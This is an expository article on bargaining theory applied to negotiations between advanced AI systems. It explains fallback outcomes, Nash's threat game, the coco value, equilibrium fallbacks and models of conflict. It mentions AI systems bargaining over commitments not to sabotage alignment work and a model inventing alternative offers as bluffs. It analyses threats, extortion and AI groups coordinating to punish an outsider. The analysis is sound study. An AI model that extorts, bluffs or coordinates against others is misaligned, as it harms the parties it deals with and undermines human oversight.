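# Fallback outcomes for negotiations between advanced AI systems

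## What a fallback outcome is and how it shapes an agreement

In bargaining theory, a fallback is the pair of payoffs that two parties get, or are treated as getting, if they reach no agreement. Economists usually call it the disagreement point. It limits what either party will accept, and in most theories it also affects how they share the gains from agreement. A fallback that favours one side tends to produce an agreement that favours the same side.

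The fallback in a negotiation between advanced AI systems may not be obvious, as it often is between people. When a house sale falls through, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the house. But if two AI systems negotiating over computing power for rival companies fail to agree, they might ignore each other or fight, and each might be able to change what would happen before the talks begin. The fallback in such a case could be any of at least four things: what each side now holds, what each could expect from open conflict, what each would have had if they had never interacted, or a default that their designers fixed in advance.

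*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale to introduce the basic quantities. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want to trade, but they disagree over the price. The £20,000 between the two limits is the surplus, the value an agreement creates beyond the sum of the two fallback payoffs.

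### The bargaining problem and its solutions

The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He defined a bargaining problem by the set of possible agreements, each written as a pair of payoffs, and the fallback, which is the outcome if the parties don't cooperate. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) lists the technical conditions. If two agreements are possible, so is any lottery between them, which makes the set convex. At least one possible agreement must leave neither side below its fallback, and the gains above the fallback must have a limit. Nothing else about the parties enters the problem, so two disputes with the same possible payoffs and the same fallback have the same solution, whatever their history.

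Nash also assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This makes the fallback easy to identify, because parties that fail to agree leave each other alone. Without that assumption, "no agreement" could mean anything from both parties walking away to one attacking the other, and most of the difficulties with fallbacks between AI systems come from this ambiguity.

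A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every such problem. The Nash bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. Nash derived it from conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- No other possible agreement is better for both sides.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same amount.
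- Changing the units in which one side's payoffs are written changes nothing of substance.
- If some agreements that the rule did not pick become unavailable, its choice stays the same. (The usual name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

To prove this, we can measure each side's gain from the fallback, in units that make both gains exactly 1 at the agreement with the largest product of gains. No agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1) would yield a product above 1. So all the agreements fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) on its outer edge. In that square, symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the original set removes only agreements that the rule did not pick, so (1, 1) is still its choice.

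In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. Bill's goods are worth 12 to him at the start, and Jack's are worth 6 to him. At the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's goods are then worth 24 to him, and Jack's are worth 11 to him. Their gains are 12 and 5, with a product of 60. The difference between the gains means little, because the units of Bill's satisfaction and Jack's are not comparable. The fallback is what each man owned before the trade, and Nash did not need to ask how they came to own it.

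The condition about unavailable agreements has drawn the most criticism. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash later had misgivings about it, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can hurt one party's prospects more than the other's, which seems to call for an adjustment. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from different axioms. Their rule finds the most each side could gain if the other got only its fallback, then picks the efficient agreement that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum gain. A party with a larger maximum gain therefore gets more.

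Both rules measure gains from the fallback, so using either one requires specifying what the fallback is. Maximising the sum of payoffs would not require a fallback, but Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that this can leave a party worse off than with no deal, which is why theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution.

### The split when value can change hands

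The arithmetic becomes very simple under transferable utility, the assumption that the sides can move value between them one for one, as with money. Suppose A and B can create 100 units together. Write dA and dB for their fallback payoffs, and let A receive x, so that B receives 100 − x. The Nash solution maximises

(x − dA) × (100 − x − dB).

The two factors are the two sides' gains. They always add up to the surplus, 100 − dA − dB, whatever x is, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

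A's share = dA + (100 − dA − dB)/2 = 50 + (dA − dB)/2.

B gets 50 − (dA − dB)/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer here, because it gives each side an equal fraction of the most it could gain, which for both sides is the entire surplus. These results require dA and dB to add up to less than 100, since otherwise there is nothing to gain from a deal.

If A and B are dividing 100 and have fallbacks of 30 and 10, the surplus is 60. Splitting the surplus equally gives A 60 and B 40. If both fallbacks rise by 20, to 50 and 30, the surplus shrinks to 20, but A still gets 60 and B 40. The split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks.

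Raising A's fallback by one unit increases A's share of the agreement by half a unit, and so does lowering B's fallback by one unit. A therefore has as much reason to make failure worse for B as to make it better for itself, which is why each side may want to choose its fallback as a threat. The agreed shares also don't show how bad failure would be. The split is the same with fallbacks of 30 and 10 as with fallbacks of 50 and 30, but a breakdown destroys 60 units of possible value in the first case and 20 in the second.

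A party's best alternative is also not always the right number to use in the formula. Suppose Aruna and Mohan would settle at £60,000, and another buyer then makes Aruna a fixed offer. Muthoo argues that an offer of £59,000 would not help her. If Mohan refuses to go above £60,000, she will still prefer selling to him, so her threat to leave is not credible. An offer above £60,000 does help, because Mohan has to match it. Economists call this the outside option principle. If some chance event might end the talks against both parties' wishes, however, what each would get after the collapse does affect the price, even if neither would choose to leave.

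*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) relates the Nash solution to two models in which the parties take turns making offers. The parties have a reason to settle early, which is impatience in the first model and the risk that talks break down in the second. As the impatience or the risk approaches zero, the outcome of each model approaches the Nash solution, provided the fallback suits the model. The right fallback is the payoffs the parties receive while they wait for a deal in the first model, and the payoffs they receive after talks collapse in the second.

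Another of Muthoo's examples shows how much this matters. A policeman catches Jake with a stolen million dollars and wants a bribe for not reporting him. Reporting Jake would earn the policeman nothing, so Jake can ignore the threat, and they split the million equally however harsh the legal penalty is. If the policeman could bind himself to report Jake whenever they failed to agree, the penalty would become part of a real fallback, and under the split formula a harsher penalty would mean a larger bribe. The two cases differ in whether the policeman can make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. People are rather bad at making such commitments, but AI systems might be much better at it.

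### What AI systems might bargain over

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, starts from that possibility. It uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. In its examples, AI systems might negotiate over how to allocate computing power among stakeholders, over legal settlements, or over compensation for their own labour or for commitments not to sabotage alignment work. They might also negotiate over the values to write into a successor system that both sides would train together and trust.

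The model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. In the bargaining phase, each credibly reports a demand and a policy for what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If the demands are incompatible, for example because Alice demands 50% and Bob has committed to demanding 70%, each carries out its policy for failure. The agents therefore jointly determine the fallback outcome through the policies they choose.

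Before that phase, each agent can restrict its own later choices. For example, it can commit to never accepting less than half, or hand its decisions to a successor that reasons in a particular way. It can also open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments, or wait and use the time to think or develop better ways to commit. Commitments may be conditional. In one deliberately simple example, Alice runs a procedure that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's procedure would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree.

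Human negotiators use cruder versions of the same tactic. Muthoo describes governments that make public promises before a negotiation so that backing down would hurt them. The side that would lose more by backing down tends to get the better terms, and if both would lose a lot, the talks may end in stalemate. DiGiovanni's agents also risk stalemate, and their commitments are firmer.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium (a state in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy) or settle on the Nash solution or any other cooperative rule. The formula in the previous section is therefore best read as a benchmark for what a given fallback would imply if both sides accepted it and shared the surplus equally. The model simplifies by assuming that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two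 of them interact at a time. It also leaves out the strategic choices of human developers, which matters here because developers would choose one of the four candidate fallbacks.

### Predicting an outcome and agreeing on a baseline

People use fallbacks both to predict agreements and to divide gains fairly, and mixing these purposes causes a good deal of confusion. To predict what deal two parties will strike, an analyst needs to know what would actually happen if they struck none. To divide gains fairly, the parties or an arbitrator may agree to measure them from a stated point that seems a reasonable place to start, even if failure to agree would not return the parties to it. Nash's framework serves both purposes, and Narahari presents it as a theory of what happens when "two players negotiate or an impartial arbitrator arbitrates". Narahari's notes also list several ways to set the fallback: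 the payoff each player can guarantee against an opponent bent on harming it, the payoffs at an equilibrium that both players find natural, or the result of threats that each chooses rationally.

The real fallback sets a floor under an agreement even when the parties measure their gains from an agreed baseline. If a division looks fair from the baseline but gives one side less than it could get by refusing, that side has good reason to refuse. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) accounts for both by letting the final allocation depend separately on the status quo and the threat point. However, it also drops Nash's symmetry condition and yields a whole class of solutions with no simple formula, rather than one definite solution.

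Fallbacks predict the behavior of human bargainers only moderately well. In an experiment reported in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), people bargained repeatedly with randomly drawn fallbacks that both sides could see. They responded about half as much as theory predicts to changes in their own fallback and in their opponent's. Where the formula implies half a unit of extra share for each extra unit of fallback, they moved by roughly a quarter of a unit. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could account for this, but risk aversion could not.

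Early language models were even less sensitive to their fallbacks. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale against copies of themselves, with a seller who would take no less than $225,000 and a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. With background information about the house in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano reached a median price of $235,000 both when the seller had a strong fallback and little time pressure and when the seller had a weak fallback and a lot of time pressure. Those models are now well out of date, and the experiment changed the fallback and the time pressure together, so the result can't show the effect of either one alone.

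Later results show models quite reliably treating the fallback as the minimum they will accept. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B in which three representatives voted on a single offer, and one "no" sent every group to its fallback payoff. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. For each of the 83 offers that would have made one group lose points, that group's representative voted no. Agreements were missed because the proposing model often made an offer that someone was bound to veto. When it could see how many groups gained under each plan, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 in 60 games to 31.

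A fallback outcome sets the least a party should accept, but it does not determine how the parties share anything above that minimum, and strong models can still yield to the other party's demands. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divides supplies with the leader of another group. Astra worked out a division worth 42 points in total, but the other leader insisted on one worth 40 and threatened to walk away, which would have left each group with 5 points. In all three runs, Astra compared 40 with the combined 10 points they would get without a deal, and accepted. The comparison was correct but incomplete. Astra could have held out, because the other leader would also have lost by walking away.

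None of this shows that the models negotiate badly in general. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used business-school exercises in which each side's fallback was private and took effect if the talks failed. In a job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents captured on average 96% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of trained students. The split formula may be a better guide for systems that can both calculate and commit than it is for people, but these experiments do not test that.

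### The example, the candidates and the tests

The following example will be used to compare the candidate fallback outcomes. Two AI systems, A and B, can create 100 units of value by pooling their computing resources, and they can transfer value one for one. Before they met, A was on course to have 40 units and B 30. A has since taken 10 from B, so A now has 50 and B has 20. This destroyed no value, so the total is 70 in both cases and pooling creates a surplus of 30. But the gap between A and B has grown from 10 to 30, and how they split the 100 units depends on that gap.

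The candidates describe this situation differently:

- Current holdings are the resources each side controls at a stated date. Today they are 50 and 20.
- The expected outcome of open conflict depends on who would probably win and on how much the fighting would destroy. The holdings alone do not determine it.
- The no-contact outcome is what each side would have had if the two had never interacted: 40 and 30.
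- A designed default is whatever pair of payoffs the developers, or the makers of the negotiation protocol, fixed in advance. Laboratory games like Ali's have one by construction. Outside the laboratory somebody would have to write it and make it stick.

B may also claim that A owes it 10 units. A claim is a separate kind of reference point that can exist alongside any of these fallbacks.

Four tests help in choosing between the candidates, and the most basic is whether anyone can compute the fallback. The split formula needs two numbers, which are easier to get for some candidates than for others. Counting the processors that A controls takes only an inventory, but working out what A would control in a world without B requires a model of a history that never happened, and two competent modellers could disagree about it.

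The next test is whether both sides can verify the fallback, since a computed number is of little use if the other side has no reason to believe it. Each side gains from overstating its own fallback. Under the formula, it gains half a unit for every unit of exaggeration the other side believes. Language models already do this occasionally. In the house negotiations that Shah and colleagues studied, OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for the human negotiators. Those bluffs were unprompted and came in a game with nothing at stake, so the incentive would be much stronger in a negotiation over real resources.

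The extortion test is whether a fallback rewards a side for becoming dangerous. A threat is a conditional plan to harm the other side, made to get a better agreement. Extortion is gaining from a threat that leaves its target worse off than if the threatener had been unable to make it. Mentioning the fallback is not in itself a threat or extortion. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) similarly classifies a negotiating vehicle's reference to a breakdown in talks as a threat only if the vehicle uses it as leverage to make the opponent change. A fallback can also reward taking things without any threat. If the sides measure gains from current holdings, A's 10 units improve its position in the talks, and a system that foresees this has a reason to take things before talks begin.

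The last test of a fallback is whether it leads to damaging conflict. This can happen directly, if talks fail and the fallback is a fight. A fallback can also do harm long before any talks, if each side uses resources to improve its position in a fight that neither intends to have. The split formula does not reflect either harm, since a fallback that ruins both sides equally yields the same shares as one that leaves both comfortable. The danger depends on how often talks fail, and agents that make firm commitments before they know each other's demands may fail to agree fairly often.

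## When each side chooses its fallback as a threat

In Nash's original model, parties that failed to agree left each other alone. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to disputes in which the parties can hurt each other. Each now decides in advance what it will do if talks fail, so the parties themselves create the fallback. The model has four steps:

1. Each party picks a threat, which is the action it must carry out if talks fail. This can be a lottery over several actions.
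2. Each party learns the other's threat.
3. Each names the payoff it demands, without seeing the other's demand.
4. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

The game is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the demands. Any pair of compatible demands that leaves nothing over is an equilibrium if both sides prefer it to the fallback, because asking for more would wreck the deal and asking for less would gain nothing. Nash narrowed down these equilibria by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the Nash bargaining solution. A party choosing its threat in step 1 can therefore assume that the Nash solution will follow, and look for the threat that leads to the best split for itself.

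The word "must" in step 1 matters because Nash assumed that the parties could not reconsider their threats. Jake could ignore the policeman's threat because the policeman was free to drop it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcement is much less of a problem between parties who deal with each other indefinitely. They also strengthen the case for the 1953 solution by developing a suggestion Nash made about the demand stage but did not pursue.

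### Why each side maximises a difference

With transferable utility, the split depends only on the difference between the two sides' fallback payoffs, dA − dB. Each side therefore chooses as its threat the action that maximises its own fallback payoff minus the other's.

This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, even if the two sides could gain a lot by cooperating in the underlying dispute. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, so there is a number v such that A can guarantee a difference of at least v and B can hold it to at most v. If an agreement creates M units in total, A ends up with (M + v)/2 and B with (M − v)/2. Several threats may be equally good, but they all lead to the same split.

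A threat helps its maker whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the maker, and the gain is half the difference. Before A took anything, A and B had fallbacks of 40 and 30 and a split of 55 to 45. Suppose that, from that position, B finds a way to disable some of A's hardware, and that using it would make B lose 5 and A lose 30.

| | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
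|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before B gains the option | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| After B gains the option | 10 | 25 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

B gains 12.5 units and A loses 12.5, though B has not touched any hardware. This is extortion, because A would have had 55 units if B had been unable to make the threat.

The formula also gives both sides a reason to spend resources on weapons they never expect to use. If B has to spend 10 units to develop its option, it still comes out 2.5 ahead, while the two systems together are 10 worse off. A might respond with a weapon that could destroy 25 of B's value without A losing anything itself. The fallbacks would then be 10 and 0, and the split would return to 55 and 45. But a breakdown would now leave the two systems with a total of 10 units instead of the original 70.

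### The coco value

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) turn the same idea into a formula that works directly on a payoff table. They call the result the coco value, short for cooperative–competitive. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

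| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Kalai and Kalai split every cell into two parts. The cooperative part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and both vendors receive it. The competitive part is half the difference, which vendor 1 gains and vendor 2 loses. Adding the parts restores the original table.

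In the cooperative game the vendors want the same thing, so they pick the cell with the largest total. That is 680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, and half of it is 340. The competitive game has these payoffs for vendor 1:

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 40 | 20 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 260 | 100 |

Vendor 1 does better at the beach whatever vendor 2 does. Vendor 2 also chooses the beach, which limits vendor 1 to 100 instead of 260. The coco value adds this 100 to vendor 1's 340 and subtracts it from vendor 2's 340, giving 440 and 240. To reach these payoffs, vendor 1 takes the beach, vendor 2 takes the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

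The vendors' threats are harmless because both would go to the beach anyway if they had no deal, so the fallback is ordinary competition. The calculation is the same when the threats are vicious. For A and B, half the total is 50 and the competitive part is −7.5 for A, so A gets 42.5 and B gets 57.5, as before.

Kalai and Kalai (2013) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that when the parties can make side payments, the solutions Nash, Raiffa, Harsanyi and Selten proposed for games with threats all give this answer. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the approach in *Cooperative strategic games* to any number of players, some of whom may have private information.

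The coco value is also the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- The two values add up to the largest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the other in every cell has the higher value.
- Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Giving a player an extra strategy never lowers that player's value.

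Kalai and Kalai defend the last axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them for it. Nash's 1953 axioms include a similar condition, as Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate. An arbiter who follows the axiom may have to reward a player for revealing a way to wreck the other player's equipment, as well as for revealing a harmless option such as a better place to sell hot dogs.

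### Threats that depend on the target paying

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, objects that the coco value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. If one player acquires an option that it doesn't care about, but which the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value awards the first player $500.

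Diffractor also doubts that such a threat belongs in the fallback. B plans to attack only because it knows that A will share the surplus afterwards. The attack is not B's best response to a breakdown, and B would regret committing to it if talks did fail.

How much this deters B depends on why talks fail. If they fail at random, equally often with and without the threat, B gains 12.5 from the threat when talks succeed and loses 5 when they fail, so the threat benefits B on average unless talks fail more than 71% of the time. Refusals provoked by the threat itself are a much stronger deterrent. If A would certainly have accepted the original deal, B gives up a sure 45 for either 57.5 if A accepts or 25 if A refuses, and is worse off on average if A refuses more than about 38% of the time.

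Diffractor argues for giving up the axiom that extra strategies never make a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, and the driver who cannot steer does well. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they take turns swerving, which would leave the driver worse off. Similarly, we might pay to avoid harm from someone who cannot help causing it, but be unwilling to pay someone who could simply choose not to cause it.

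Diffractor proposes instead that the fallback must be an equilibrium, meaning that each side's fallback action is its best response to the other's, judged only by what happens after a breakdown. The parties then share the surplus equally, as before. In our example, attacking after talks have failed would lower B's payoff by 5 with no benefit to B, so B would not attack. The fallback therefore stays at 40 and 30, and the split stays at 55 to 45.

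The equilibrium could be a Nash equilibrium, in which the players act independently, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a shared source of randomness, and neither can gain by ignoring the recommendation. Agents that can carry out any joint agreement can presumably carry out a joint fallback too. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is another correlated equilibrium.

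An equilibrium fallback excludes threats that would hurt the side carrying them out, but it can still include aggression that benefits the aggressor. If A can take 10 units from B at no loss to itself, doing so is A's best response to a breakdown. The equilibrium fallback is then 50 for A and 20 for B, and A gets 65 of the 100 units in the agreement.

A more basic difficulty is that a game may have many equilibria, as Diffractor acknowledges. Suppose that A and B both want the same data centre, and that each can insist or yield if talks fail. If only one insists, that party gets 70 and the other gets 20. If both yield, they get 40 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. It is an equilibrium for A to insist and B to yield, and so is the reverse. With 100 units to divide, A gets 75 if the parties use the first equilibrium as the fallback and 25 if they use the second. Mixtures of the two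 produce every split in between, so the parties have to bargain over which equilibrium to use.

Nash's threat game gives a single answer here. Insisting is the best threat for both sides, so the fallback is 0 and 0 and the split is 50–50. This fair-looking split depends on a fallback in which both sides lose everything.

The same difficulty arises in the case of the $1,000 threat. If attacking A's hardware did not lower B's payoff, B would be indifferent between attacking and holding back after a breakdown, so both would be equilibria. The fallback would be 10 for A and 30 for B if B attacked, giving a 40–60 split, and 40 for A and 30 for B if B held back, giving a 55–45 split. Requiring an equilibrium does not by itself rule out threats that are harmless to the side making them, and these threats gain that side the most.

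With three or more parties, an equilibrium fallback can also fail to keep every party in a deal. Treutlein describes a game in which the only Nash equilibrium gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 5, 5 and 15. A deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating without player 3, who then gets at most 5 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 15. No agreement gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15.

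### The reply from updateless decision theory

In a comment on Diffractor's post, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski questions the idea that threats are suspect if their makers would regret carrying them out. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best in advance and sticks to it even when a particular step turns out to be costly. Such an agent can decide to drive straight ahead whenever bargaining breaks down, because this policy changes what other drivers agree to. On this view, the fallback in the coco value is not an absurd hypothetical, although Demski finds the Chicken example somewhat compelling.

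Demski adds that an equilibrium fallback would give agents a reason to change their preferences before talks begin. If B replaced itself with a successor that enjoyed damaging A's hardware, attacking would become a best response and the threat would count again. Demski does not consider this a very strong argument, because agents may have reasons to misrepresent or modify their preferences under the coco value too.

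The main reply shows that a threat can be rational to adopt, but not that the target should give in to it. An updateless target can also choose a policy, and refusing to pay looks attractive in advance if it discourages threats. Treutlein thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and concludes that they should not measure their gains from a fallback an opponent created as a threat. But if B always punishes refusal and A always refuses, they end up with 25 and 10. Nash's model avoids this outcome because his players share the surplus whatever the threats were. This assumption may well be the weakest part of the model when applied to AI systems that can commit to policies. Diffractor's later ROSE value and surrogate goals (extra goals meant to attract threats away from what an agent values) are attempts to make threats less rewarding.

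Demski also suggests that the fallback should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. But parties that reach an agreement never find out what would have happened otherwise. Demski tentatively proposes assuming that some talks will fail, and basing the fallback on what is observed when they do.

### When bargaining is worse than no deal

Both sides prefer the agreement to the fallback their threats have created, but a party can still end up worse off than if both sides had simply pursued their own interests. Treutlein gives an example in which this happens under Nash's solution. In the table, the target picks a row, the threatener picks a column, and the target's payoff comes first.

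| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, the target prefers row 2 whatever the threatener does, and the threatener's best response is column 2, so each gets 3. If the threatener can commit to column 3, it can reduce the target's fallback payoff from 3 to −3 while reducing its own from 3 to 2.

Without side payments, the largest product of gains over that fallback comes from a lottery between the cells (2, 5) and (4, 4), which gives the target 2.5 and the threatener 4.75. The target gets more than its fallback of −3 but less than the 3 it would have had with no bargaining and no threats. With side payments, it gets even less. The highest total payoff is 8 and the target's fallback is 5 below the threatener's, so the coco value gives the target 1.5 and the threatener 6.5.

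### Threats without commitment

People can rarely commit as firmly as Nash's players do. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) studied what happens when one side can choose whether to do serious damage after talks fail. Pairs of online participants had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens. If they failed, they got announced fallback payoffs, which varied from round to round. In one version, player B could then press a red button that cut A's payoff to zero and B's own to 9. In another, B first had to arm the button, and A could see whether B did so during the talks.

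Pressing the button always cost B at least 21 tokens and brought no later benefit, since partners changed every round. A purely selfish and rational B would never press it, and an A who knew this would ignore the button. Heinicke and colleagues therefore assume that B may be spiteful or impulsive and presses the button with some probability s. The fallback becomes a weighted average of the ordinary payoffs and the payoffs after B presses the button.

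When both players care only about their own payoffs and B is merely impulsive, the split is a weighted average as well. With ordinary fallbacks of 60 for A and 30 for B, B's share is

(1 − s) × 35 + s × 54.5.

If B will certainly press the button, B gains 19.5 tokens, as in Nash's model. If s is one in ten, B gains about 2.

In the experiment, 85% of B players never pressed the button, and fewer than 3% of rounds ended with its use. B players got better terms when they reached agreements, but across all rounds they earned no more than B players in a version without the button. A players lost 2.5 tokens per round on average. Combined payoffs fell by just over 3% when the button was always ready, and by 3.7% when B had to arm it. Some of the loss came from use of the button. Much of the rest came from agreements in rounds where the pair would have done better to walk away, because their fallbacks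 added up to more than 100 tokens.

Threats did work in some cases. A players who had been making low offers raised them by about 8 tokens after B armed the button. When A's fallback was 60 and B's was 30, B players who could arm the button earned 6.7 tokens more than B players who couldn't, and A players earned 9.8 less. A had the most to lose in this kind of case and B the least, so the direction of the effect fits the theory, but B's gain was only about a third of what a fully committed B would get.

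Threats between AI systems could still benefit the side that makes them. In the experiment, A had good reason to doubt B's threat. If B were an AI system that could prove it would carry out its threat, s would be 1, and the model predicts a large gain for B and no destruction, as long as A gives in.

### What can be computed

With two sides and transferable utility, finding the best threats means solving a two-player zero-sum game. This is essentially the same problem as linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Von Stengel (2024), in *Zero-sum games and linear programming duality*, gives a corrected proof of the link. Computers can therefore find the threats and the coco value in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the payoff table's size. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports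 a newer linear programming algorithm from OpenAI whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

Correlated equilibria can also be computed efficiently. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) gives a general method for finding exact ones in polynomial time. For two sides with an explicit payoff table, linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. The obstacle is getting both sides to accept this or any other criterion for choosing an equilibrium.

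Nash equilibria are harder to find. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general method is known, and most researchers believe that none exists. It is also NP-hard to tell whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither side gets a negative payoff, so negotiators who want a mild equilibrium as the fallback may have no efficient way to find one.

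Borgs and colleagues' own results concern larger groups. The minimax punishment of a player is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. This is easy to compute in two-player games, but with three players it is NP-hard even to approximate closely. The proof turns a map-colouring puzzle into a game. Two punishers each secretly pick one of n places on a map and one of three colours for it. The third player wins by guessing a place that one of them picked, and also wins if their colours conflict. If three colours are enough for the map, the punishers can follow a valid colouring and limit the third player's chance of winning to 1/n. If three colours are not enough, the chance is measurably higher, because the punishers cannot avoid conflicts without making their places easier to guess. Anyone who could compute the minimax punishment accurately could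 therefore solve the colouring puzzle, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, by Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, shows that the computation is manageable when the target has only a few options. The hardness also depends on the punishers randomising independently. If they share a source of randomness that the target cannot see, they can act as one player, and the problem becomes an ordinary zero-sum game again. AI systems could probably arrange this quite easily, which would make it simpler for a group of them to work out how to punish an outsider.

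Some of Hansen and colleagues' running-time estimates rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the best algorithms for certain hard problems must be. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of that conjecture and published a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The NP-hardness results do not rely on the conjecture, and disproving it would not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*.

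All of these algorithms start from a complete table of payoffs. Kalai and Kalai note that even the minimax value is a poor guide to some zero-sum games, such as chess, because nobody can compute it. Two AI systems planning for a breakdown in negotiations would face a much larger game than chess, and neither would know all the moves available to the other. They would have to estimate the payoffs from carrying out their threats.

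## The expected outcome of open conflict

If two AI systems would fight after their talks failed, each system's fallback is the outcome it can expect from the fight. This is a forecast that depends on which system would probably win and how much each would lose by fighting. In Nash's model of threats, by contrast, each party chooses what it would do if talks failed for the effect of that threat on the agreed split.

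Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models war as a costly lottery. Each side has some chance of winning everything in dispute, and each loses something by fighting even if it wins.

In our example, the winner of a fight would control both systems' computing resources and could create the full 100 units alone. Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. A can then expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25, and B can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45. Together they can expect 70, so an agreement creates a surplus of 30. Splitting it equally gives A 40 and B 60.

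A holds 50 units today and B holds 20. A split based on those holdings would give A 65 and B 35. But B is more likely to win a fight and can expect 45 from one, so it has good reason to reject 35.

### The bargaining range

Write p for A's chance of winning, and cA and cB for the two costs. A prefers an agreement to fighting if its share is more than 100p − cA. B prefers an agreement if its own share is more than 100(1 − p) − cB, which leaves A less than 100p + cB. The agreements that both prefer to fighting are therefore those with

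100p − cA < A's share < 100p + cB.

This is the bargaining range. In the example it runs from 25 to 55, and its width of 30 equals the amount the fight would destroy. The range exists however lopsided the odds are. Even if A were certain to win, it could expect only 85 from fighting, so B could avoid the fight by offering A 90.

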